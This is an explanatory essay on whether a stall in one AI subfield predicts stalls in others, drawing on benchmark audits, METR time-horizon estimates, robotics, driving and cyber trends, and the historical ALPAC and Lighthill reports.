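# Does slow progress in one AI subfield predict slow progress in others?

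## What does it mean for a subfield of AI to slow down?

A subfield of artificial intelligence (AI) is a line of research with its own tasks, tests and specialists, such as translating between languages, mathematics, writing software, robotics, or finding objects in photographs. Subfields advance at different speeds, and forecasters have sometimes treated slow progress in one as a warning about the others, especially when the slow one looks basic. They reason, roughly, that if machines still cannot do something simple, harder things must be a long way off.

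That argument works only if the subfield has really slowed down and its slowdown is somehow connected to what happens elsewhere. Both conditions are harder to establish than they look.

### How researchers score progress

Most evidence about how fast a subfield is progressing comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The frontier score is the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. When the frontier score hardly rises for a while, the subfield has reached a plateau, at least on that benchmark.

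Image segmentation is the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to which object or category. It is a natural candidate for a foundational task, meaning one whose output or learned features other tasks seem to need. For example, a robot will presumably have trouble picking up a cup if it cannot tell which pixels show the cup. The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. If a person marks 100 pixels as "cup", the system also marks 100, and the two masks share 80, then together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels. The overlap score for cups is 80/120, or 0.67. The benchmark averages this score over all categories. With only these two categories, a system that scores 0.67 on cups and 0.91 on roads has an mIoU of 0.79, even if roads fill a hundred times as many pixels.

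A perfect score of 1.0 may be out of reach because the people who draw the reference masks disagree about edges. If two careful annotators each mark 100 pixels and agree on 95 of them, their overlap is 95/105, or about 0.90. A system that drew exactly what one annotator would have drawn would therefore score only about 0.90 against the other's mask.

Percentage points mislead in a different way. A rise from 89% to 91% looks trivial beside a rise from 50% to 60%. But the errors fell from 11% to 9% in one case, which removes 18% of them, and from 50% to 40% in the other, which removes 20%. Measured by the share of remaining mistakes that disappeared, the two steps are nearly the same size. A curve that bends toward the top of the chart can therefore hide steady improvement. (It can also hide nothing at all. On a test of 500 problems, two points is ten problems, and chance alone moves the difference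 between two scores by about that much.)

### Four reasons for a flat curve

A frontier score can stop rising because systems are close to the highest value the benchmark allows, which is called saturation. It can also stop because the test contains errors that no amount of skill will overcome, or because researchers have moved on to other work and nobody is trying very hard to raise it. Finally, systems may really have failed to improve despite serious effort. Only this last case is the kind of slowdown that worries forecasters.

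Saturation is common, though how common depends on how it is measured. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is how much the gap would be expected to vary by chance. It then converted the result, R, into an index equal to exp(−R²), where a value near 1 means that the five leading models are indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

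The count of "nearly half" mixes two of the causes. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling, but the true ceiling is rarely known, so they use the best score yet reached. Five models bunched together at 30% can then get as high an index as five bunched at 98%. They call bunching well below the ceiling stagnation, but concede that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. The count is also uncertain because the index is sensitive to how much weight it gives to the size of the test. When they gave size its full weight, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

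### When the test is wrong

In 2026, errors turned up in two of the best-known AI benchmarks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts test errors into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that expects "4" and marks "4.00" as incorrect.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 problems drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed. It then writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had produced this version of the benchmark in 2024, then asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

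OpenAI had at least six experienced programmers review each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of those problems had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for three.

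About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, three points above the frontier at the time. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over half a year removed 24% of all errors. If the flawed problems really were impossible, it removed 69% of the avoidable errors.

But not all of the flawed problems were impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's release notes that the task had left out. OpenAI also found that every model it probed could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems, which means that the models had met those problems in training. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%. If OpenAI's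 count is right, that model must have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems. Anthropic argues that memorised answers do not explain the improvement. The model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at only 5–10%, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". In any case, the plateau ended within months, and it had been poor evidence that coding systems had stopped improving.

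Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and found that many would not have been accepted. A score can therefore overstate how much useful work models can do, even if it understates what they could do under fair tests.

Switching to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, on which the frontier score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests reject good solutions and some because they accept incomplete ones.

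The mathematical case is simpler. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed on June 12, and the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which is 42% of the original 350. If every one of those errors had been a wrong answer key, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58%. The correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The old version was therefore still of some use for comparing models, but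 it was badly off as a measure of how much room for improvement was left.

### Telling the causes apart

An outside observer can check for each cause, given some patience and access to the problems.

| Cause of the plateau | What to check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Give old and new systems a harder test of the same skill | The new systems are clearly better on the harder test |
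| Errors in the test | Have experts work through the problems that the best systems fail | Good answers marked wrong, or questions with no single right answer |
| Researchers leaving | Count new entries and papers, then run current systems on the old benchmark | Few recent attempts, and a jump when somebody finally tries |
| Real failure to improve | Run all of the checks above | Many serious attempts, sound problems, room to rise, and harder tests flat too |

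Showing that a failure is real requires ruling out the other explanations, which takes work. Three experts screened each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but they missed the flaws. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that tasks written by specialists often contain hidden assumptions that human reviewers cannot reliably catch. Changes in testing conditions can also shift scores on their own. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly on re-evaluation. Some of the apparent progress between the old scores and the new ones therefore came from the change in testing.

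If the checks confirm that a stall is real, other technologies offer a rough guide to how long it might last. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) traces eleven measures, among them bridge spans, tractor fuel efficiency and the temperature at which materials superconduct. It identifies 18 plateaus, which lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21. Many ended, including a 46-year plateau in the height of the tallest structure, which began in 1963, and a 45-year plateau in the longest bridge span. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, after which progress stopped for 19.

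AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, identified these plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. At least three were still continuing when the data ended, so the true average length is probably greater. The cases show that a long plateau doesn't prove a permanent limit, but they don't show that AI plateaus will last for decades. Some proposed explanations don't involve technical difficulty. Several plateaus fall in the Second World War, when research priorities changed, and cheap fuel may have weakened the incentive to build more efficient tractors.

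### Three claims inside "A predicts B"

Suppose subfield A really has slowed. The claim that this predicts a slowdown in subfield B can mean at least three things.

A link between progress in subfields A and B may mean any of three things. It may mean that systems that are good at A are also good at B. This is a claim about levels, and a researcher can test it by running many systems on benchmarks for both. It may mean that B tends to progress slowly in the same years as A. This is a claim about rates, and testing it requires a record of both subfields over many years. Or it may mean that B cannot advance until A does, which is a claim about dependence. People move from the claim about levels to the other two without noticing, because evidence about levels is the easiest to collect.

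An invented example shows how much levels and rates can differ. A laboratory releases a small, a medium and a large model every year and tests them on translation and geometry. Each cell gives the translation score, then the geometry score.

| Year | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 30 | 50, 40 | 60, 50 |
| 2 | 50, 30 | 60, 40 | 70, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 40 | 60, 50 | 70, 60 |
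| 4 | 60, 40 | 70, 50 | 80, 60 |

In every year, the model that translates best is also best at geometry. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the two subfields never improve in the same year. Translation gains ten points in year 2, none in year 3 and ten in year 4, while geometry gains ten points in year 3 and none in the other two years. A forecaster who saw translation stall in year 3 and relied on the 0.89 correlation to predict a bad year for geometry would have been wrong.

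Benchmark scores can be highly correlated even if slowdowns in different subjects never coincide. Larger models might be better at everything, which would produce the correlation, while the yearly gains come from training data that a laboratory collects for one subject at a time.

Showing that subfield B depends on subfield A takes different evidence from showing that their progress is correlated. If B improves a great deal while A stands still, B did not need A to improve, even if the two are correlated. B may also need A to reach only a certain level. A robot might manage to grasp a cup with a segmentation mask that overlaps the true one by 0.67, while a surgical robot cutting around a blood vessel might need a far better mask. If segmentation stalled at 0.67, it would hold back the surgical robot but not the grasping robot, so anyone who claims that B depends on A has to say how good A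 must be.

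## How unevenly do AI subfields advance?

AI systems are much better at some things than at others. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the best model on a clock-reading test read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Both results are from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). These results show differences in how well AI performs. Interpreting slow progress in one subfield also requires knowing how much rates of progress differ, because if they normally differ a lot, one slow subfield is not unusual.

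Rates of progress are hard to compare across subfields because each measures progress in different units. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early attempt, covering logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. It used hardware as a common reference, comparing the gains from better algorithms with those from faster computers. Algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. However, the data were often noisy, and a comparison with hardware can't show whether, say, coding is advancing faster than driving.

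### Measuring progress in human working time

The closest thing today to a common unit for comparing AI subfields is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced it for software tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores others had published.

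The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. The probability of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h))), where h is the horizon and β is the slope. A task of length h has even odds, and each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. (For multiple-choice tests, METR adds a term for lucky guesses.)

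When a benchmark has separate published scores for easy, medium and hard problems, researchers can estimate both the horizon h and β. Often the only published score is an overall percentage, which fits many combinations of h and β. In those cases, METR assumes that β is 0.6 and finds the h that reproduces the score.

The assumed slope has a large effect on the results. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person two minutes, and a model solves 12% of them. With a slope of 0.6, the model's horizon is 12 seconds, but with a slope of 1.2 it is 38 seconds. Doubling the slope also halves the estimated growth rate, because a given rise in score then represents half as many doublings of the horizon. METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had better data. On its own software tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench,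 a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6, the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

The human times are also uncertain. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, timed himself on a small sample of mathematics problems and used his times from preparing for job interviews for the programming problems.

Measuring ability by task length doesn't make sense for some skills, such as video understanding. A question about a long video isn't necessarily a long task, because a person can skip to the relevant part. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR left video understanding out of its main comparison.

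### What METR found in 2025

Software tasks, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the horizon doubled about every three months.

Visual computer use, in which a model operates a desktop or website much as a person would, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those of the leading group. Models could handle tasks of a few minutes at most. But those horizons were growing at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind.

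Tesla's driving software was the slow case, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a different method here, converting the average distance between disengagements (moments when the human driver takes over) into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It multiplied the result by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to estimate how long the software has an even chance of driving without a disengagement. If disengagements come at a constant rate, averaging one every 100 minutes, that time is 69 minutes.

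The 20-month figure describes only Tesla's product, which was probably not at the frontier of its subfield. METR acknowledges that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its own figure.

Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains. METR warns that any single benchmark's figure is noisy, and that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would bias the sample towards fast subfields. It adds that benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can train models on similar tasks more readily than on most real work, and that the sample hardly covers the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

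The study also had almost no domains with short horizons. METR could not say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate, and it was especially uncertain about OSWorld, its main test of computer use, because it lacked the scores to estimate the slope.

### Did computer use catch up?

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks in desktop and web applications. Computer science students solve about 72% of them. According to Stanford HAI, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. OpenAI then reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

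METR's method allows a rough conversion of OSWorld scores into doublings of the time horizon. If every OSWorld task took the same time and the slope were 0.6, the rise from 12% in spring 2024 to 86% in August 2026 would amount to a little over six doublings, or one every four to five months. With a slope of 1.2, it would be one every nine months, so computer use didn't stall in either case.

The subfield looks much less advanced on longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times longer than the original tasks. To file an expenses claim in one task, the agent has to read the policy, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, recover an employee's details from an old report, and change its plan when a new email arrives. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified,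 completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the headline figure counts a task only if the agent earns full marks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests agents on the same tasks, calls this binary accuracy and distinguishes it from partial accuracy, the average share of credit earned. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on partial accuracy. An agent that had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently, would complete only a quarter of its tasks, so an agent can do most things right and still get a low binary score. Binary accuracy still matters, because a single wrong figure makes an expenses claim incorrect.

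Success also depends on task length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The causes of failure have changed since the original benchmark, when inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts. The newer agents click well enough, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives partway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work.

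The drop is smaller on another successor, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks link an average of 9.2 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, against 83.4% on OSWorld. How capable AI appears at computer use in 2026 therefore depends heavily on which harder test is used.

AI has kept improving at computer use, but it still lags behind its performance on software tasks. By 2026, the best measured time horizons on software tasks exceeded ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which cautions that these tasks have checkable specifications. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fail most of the tasks that take under 45 minutes. If those results represent long computer work in general, the software horizon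 is still at least 13 times as long as the computer-use horizon.

### Driving

The evidence on Tesla has become harder to interpret since METR's study. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a volunteer-run tracker showed one critical disengagement about every 340 miles. Owners log problems on the car's screen, and the most active get weekly recognition from the tracker. Roth's personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, follows what is apparently the same data into May 2026. Miles between critical disengagements seemed to rise 20-fold with version 14.1 of the software, then fell almost to the level of version 13 when 14.2 came out. At METR's estimated rate, a 20-fold improvement would take about seven years. A measure that swings this much between software versions is a poor basis for estimating any growth rate.

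Driverless taxi use has grown quickly. In California, weekly paid trips rose from near zero in mid-2023 to about 284,000 in late 2025, nearly all of them Waymo's. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service grew from 1.5 million trips in 2022 to an estimated 11 million in 2025, doubling every 12 to 13 months. Stanford HAI, which compiles both series, notes that these services operate mostly in good weather, with people on call to take over remotely. Trip counts also grow when a company buys more cars or wins a new permit, so they are a better measure of how widely the technology is used than of how well it drives.

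### Robotics

Results also vary within robotics. On RLBench, a set of 18 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in January 2026. In the 2025 competition for BEHAVIOR-1K, which simulates long household chores, the winning team completed 12.4% of the tasks in full and about 26% of the subgoals. Stanford HAI's summary presents the 12% as the success rate on "real household tasks", but the tasks were simulated.

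The pattern is similar outside simulation. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) sorted physical tasks by how close they are to commercial use. Robots already pick and place warehouse items of varying weight and fragility, apparently with more than 99% reliability. They can sort packages in a laboratory at around a quarter of human speed. Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture is at the earliest stage, since a person drove all the screws in the closest demonstration.

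Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck in robotics as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A robot that can open one lock may not be able to open another. Transfer matters more in homes than in warehouses, where operators can design the surroundings around the robot. A claim that robotics is advancing slowly should therefore specify which robot and setting it refers to.

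### Cyber tasks

By contrast, AI agents have improved very quickly at hacking tasks. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security challenges, the share that agents solved without guidance rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% by early 2026. Stanford HAI found no steeper rise on any of the agent benchmarks it reviewed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons on its own set of security tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were then well above that trend. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks, at the same reliability, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

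The newest cyber results are close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each task, because without the cap success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the two models mark a new trend or a one-off jump.

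### Progress that shrank on retesting

The gains discussed so far clearly happened, though they were hard to measure. In some subfields, researchers who repeated earlier experiments had trouble finding the reported gains.

Pruning means deleting parts of a neural network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. For *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues collected results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of networks under controlled conditions. More than a quarter of the papers had not compared their method with any earlier pruning method, and the rest used such varied tests that their results could not be compared. The team concluded that nobody could say how much the subfield had progressed in three decades. They did not conclude that it had made no progress, although people sometimes cite the paper as if it had shown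 this.

The evidence on metric learning is more damaging. This subfield trains networks to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that some of these papers had given the new method a better underlying network than the old one, or had tuned their settings on the test data. Under the same training conditions, the improvements were "marginal at best". A separate comparison by Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) also found that the methods performed much more similarly than the literature suggested.

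Nobody could verify pruning's earlier gains, but the subfield later produced a substantial one. Huan Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is the State of Neural Network Pruning So Confusing?*, found that several papers had used badly chosen training settings, which distorted comparisons between methods. But in *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) showed that they could delete at least half the weights of very large language models in one pass, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. The traditional approach of deleting the smallest weights loses far more accuracy at that level.

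### How large is the spread?

The table compares the main measurements. "Errors removed" is the share of failures at the start of the period that were gone by the end.

| Subfield and measure | Level | Rate | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions (METR) | 50–200 minutes at 50% success | Doubling every 2–6 months | To mid-2025 |
| Software (METR data, AISI's calculation) | Above 10 hours at 50% success | 80% horizon doubling every 4.2 months | Late 2024 to spring 2026 |
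| Cyber tasks (AISI) | Longest tasks nearly all solved | Doubling every 4.7 months, earlier estimate 8 | Late 2024 to February 2026; level from spring 2026 |
| Cybench (Stanford HAI) | 93% | 92% of errors removed | 2024 to early 2026 |
| Computer use, time horizon (METR) | 40–100 times shorter than software | Similar to software | To mid-2025 |
| Computer use, OSWorld (Stanford HAI, Yutori) | 86.0% | 84% of errors removed | 2024 to August 2026 |
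| Computer use, OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% completed, 54.8% partial | No earlier scores | June 2026 |
| Tesla driving (METR) | No reliable current figure | Doubling every 20 months | To mid-2025 |
| Apollo Go trips (Stanford HAI) | 11 million a year | Doubling every 12–13 months | 2022 to 2025 |
| Robot arm in simulation, RLBench (Stanford HAI) | 89.4% | 80% of errors removed | 2022 to January 2026 |
| Simulated housework, BEHAVIOR-1K (Stanford HAI) | 12.4% completed | One competition only | 2025 |

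In 2025, AI time horizons in software and computer use differed by a factor of 40 to 100. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Rates of progress differ less. Horizons double every three months in mathematics contests and every 20 months for Tesla's driving software, almost a sevenfold difference. At those rates, a horizon grows 16-fold in a year in mathematics and by about half in driving. But the driving estimate relies on volunteers' logs of a single company's cars. Without it, METR's doubling times range from about two to six months, a threefold difference.

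Measurement could account for much of that factor of three. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks changed by a factor of 1.7 in three months. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days, against 182 for METR's agents. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a change of test or testing conditions might produce a factor of two between subfields. A factor of seven would be harder to attribute to measurement, but the Tesla data are too weak to establish one.

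## How could a slowdown spread from one subfield to another?

Subfields normally advance at different speeds, so slow progress in one is weak evidence about the rest unless something connects them. Two subfields would tend to slow down together if one needs the other's output, or if both rely on the same technique or budget. But researchers may find a way round a stalled task, so that the other subfield need not slow down, or leave it for a neighbouring task, which speeds up progress there. A forecaster who knows only that one subfield has stalled therefore can't tell whether the next will slow down, carry on or accelerate.

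### Dependence on another subfield's output

Suppose a robot clears a table by marking out the objects, identifying them and picking them up. If each stage works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all three work about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

If segmentation stays at 90% while identification and grasping halve their error rates every year, the robot's overall success rises from 73% to 81% in the first year, then to 86%, 88% and 89%. It can never pass 90%. But because it gains eight points in the first year, someone tracking only overall success might not notice the stall. Had segmentation improved at the same pace as the other stages, overall success would have reached 96% in the third year instead of 88%. The effect of a stall can therefore take years to become visible in a later task that depends on the stalled one, and it appears as a gradual flattening.

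The 73% figure assumes that the three stages fail independently. If all three fail on the same cluttered tables, overall success could be as high as 90%, and if no two stages ever fail on the same table, it would be 70%. A later stage can also correct an earlier mistake, as when a gripper feels the edge of a cup after the camera has misjudged its position.

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, strongly influenced the idea that vision works like a pipeline. In Marr's account, the visual system starts with edges and other local changes in brightness. It then works out the depth and slant of the visible surfaces and uses those to build a three-dimensional description of the object's shape. Finally, it recognizes the object by comparing that description with shapes in memory.

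Researchers who adopted this order usually put segmentation somewhere between edge detection and recognition, because a program must identify which edges belong to a shape before it can compare that shape with others. An image with 20 edge fragments contains about a million possible groups (2²⁰), most of which mix pieces of different objects. Segmenting the image first leaves only a few candidates to compare. On this view, a stall in segmentation should eventually hold back recognition and everything that relies on it.

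Marr himself was doubtful about segmentation. He asked whether a nose is an object, or a head, or a man on horseback, and concluded that the answer depends on what the viewer wants to know. In the 1990s, the psychologist Mary Peterson found that people more readily see a region as the foreground when its outline is a familiar shape, which suggests that recognition can guide segmentation rather than only follow it. Recognition programs also improved without first needing better segmentation.

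Even a task that uses another task's output may not need that output to improve. *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* (2017) tested this with parsing, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and sentiment analysis, which identifies opinions in text. Grammatical structure can show, for example, which of two phones a customer prefers. The paper tried four parsers of differing accuracy in the same sentiment system, and the results were about equally good with all of them. A few years without progress in parsing would therefore not have held the system back, even though it parsed every sentence.

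### Shared methods

Two subfields that don't depend on each other can also stall together if both rely on a technique that can't be improved much further. The history of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, shows how closely a shared technique can link progress in different subfields.

Speech recognition benefited early from deep networks. In 2011, Microsoft researchers used them to cut the share of words a system got wrong in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. A year later, a team at the University of Toronto entered a deep network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Deep networks took longer to succeed in language, where neural translation systems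 became competitive around 2014 and 2015. Google began moving its translation service to them in late 2016.

The transformer, a type of neural network, was first used for language and later for vision. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation. It updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from the other words, and it learns how much weight to give each one. In 2020, another Google team cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the squares to a transformer as if they were words. When the team trained it on 1.3 million images, it did worse than comparable networks designed for vision. With up to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

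Even the transformer contained parts that came from computer vision. Each of its layers uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer unchanged. Microsoft researchers became known for using these connections in image classification in 2015.

Gains clearly spread along this route, with delays of one to five years. A clean example of a stall that spread the same way is harder to find. The best early candidate comes from the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which opens with a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Lighthill thought that one obstacle, which he called the combinatorial explosion, lay behind disappointments in several subfields, including theorem proving, speech recognition and general problem solving.

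Many programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps. If a program has ten options at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. A computer that is ten times faster can look only one step further ahead in the same time. Better hardware therefore did little for any subfield that relied on this kind of search.

Lighthill was an outsider who had spent two months on his survey, but he reported that people who worked on theorem proving gave the same explanation. He also found an exception in DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It did relatively well because its designers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge of chemistry. A subfield that shared the weakness could therefore overcome it independently of the others, if it had specialised knowledge to add.

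If segmentation stalls because deep learning is reaching its limits, other subfields that use deep learning should soon slow too, even if they don't need segmented images. But if the cause is that annotators disagree about where a cup ends, there is no reason to expect mathematics or translation to slow. When subfields are linked by a shared method, the reason one stalled matters more than how basic its task looks.

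### Shared money: the ALPAC report

A failure in one subfield can make sponsors reluctant to pay for others. The two standard examples are government-commissioned reviews. People often blame one from 1966 for ending machine translation research in the United States and one from 1973 for ending AI research in Britain. In both cases, the funders' actions differed from what the reviewers wrote.

By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's report, concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody was about to. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations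 of Russian physics documents took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

Slow progress was only part of the case against machine translation. The committee also found plenty of human translators looking for work. The Air Force's system, whose output people had to edit, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. The committee conceded that it might have taken a different attitude if machine translation had been urgently needed. An equally slow subfield might have kept its funding if its sponsors had needed the result more.

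ALPAC did not want cuts to spread. It recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and argued that funders should judge this work as science, regardless of what it contributed to translation. Some of those involved feared that officials would overlook the distinction between the two fields. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy committee that reviewed the report, wrote in a covering letter that this was why ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, had prepared a separate statement. Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five research centres.

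The funders' response is less clear. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, recalls that the money was "abruptly cut off". But according to Hutchins, the translation project Lehmann led at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Another project, at Wayne State University, lasted until 1972.

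Other projects had ended before the committee reported. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* shortly after the report came out, described sponsors who had been growing pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years.

The committee's list of grants doesn't quite fit that account either. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, then jumped to $2.0 million in 1964 before dropping to $680,000 the next year. The NSF's grants totaled roughly $650,000 for 1961 and $1.5 million for 1964. These totals cover related research as well as translation. Hutchins notes that some of the NSF money went to a University of Pennsylvania group whose work was not considered directly related to translation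 even then. Some sponsors were withdrawing from translation before 1966 while others were still spending more on language research, so the report probably hastened a decline that had already begun in places.

The cuts seem to have fallen mainly on machine translation in the United States. Research on it continued in Europe and Japan, and other work on language survived in the United States. For example, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in English about toy blocks, attracted much attention in the early 1970s. One well-known program isn't enough to show that language research as a whole kept its funding. Still, the ALPAC episode is better evidence that a subfield can lose its own support after a long disappointment than that the loss will spread to other subfields.

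### Shared money: the Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's survey while the AI group in Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer. Lighthill sorted AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a middle category he called building robots, which was meant to connect the other two. It included general research on problem solving, language, vision and hand-eye coordination.

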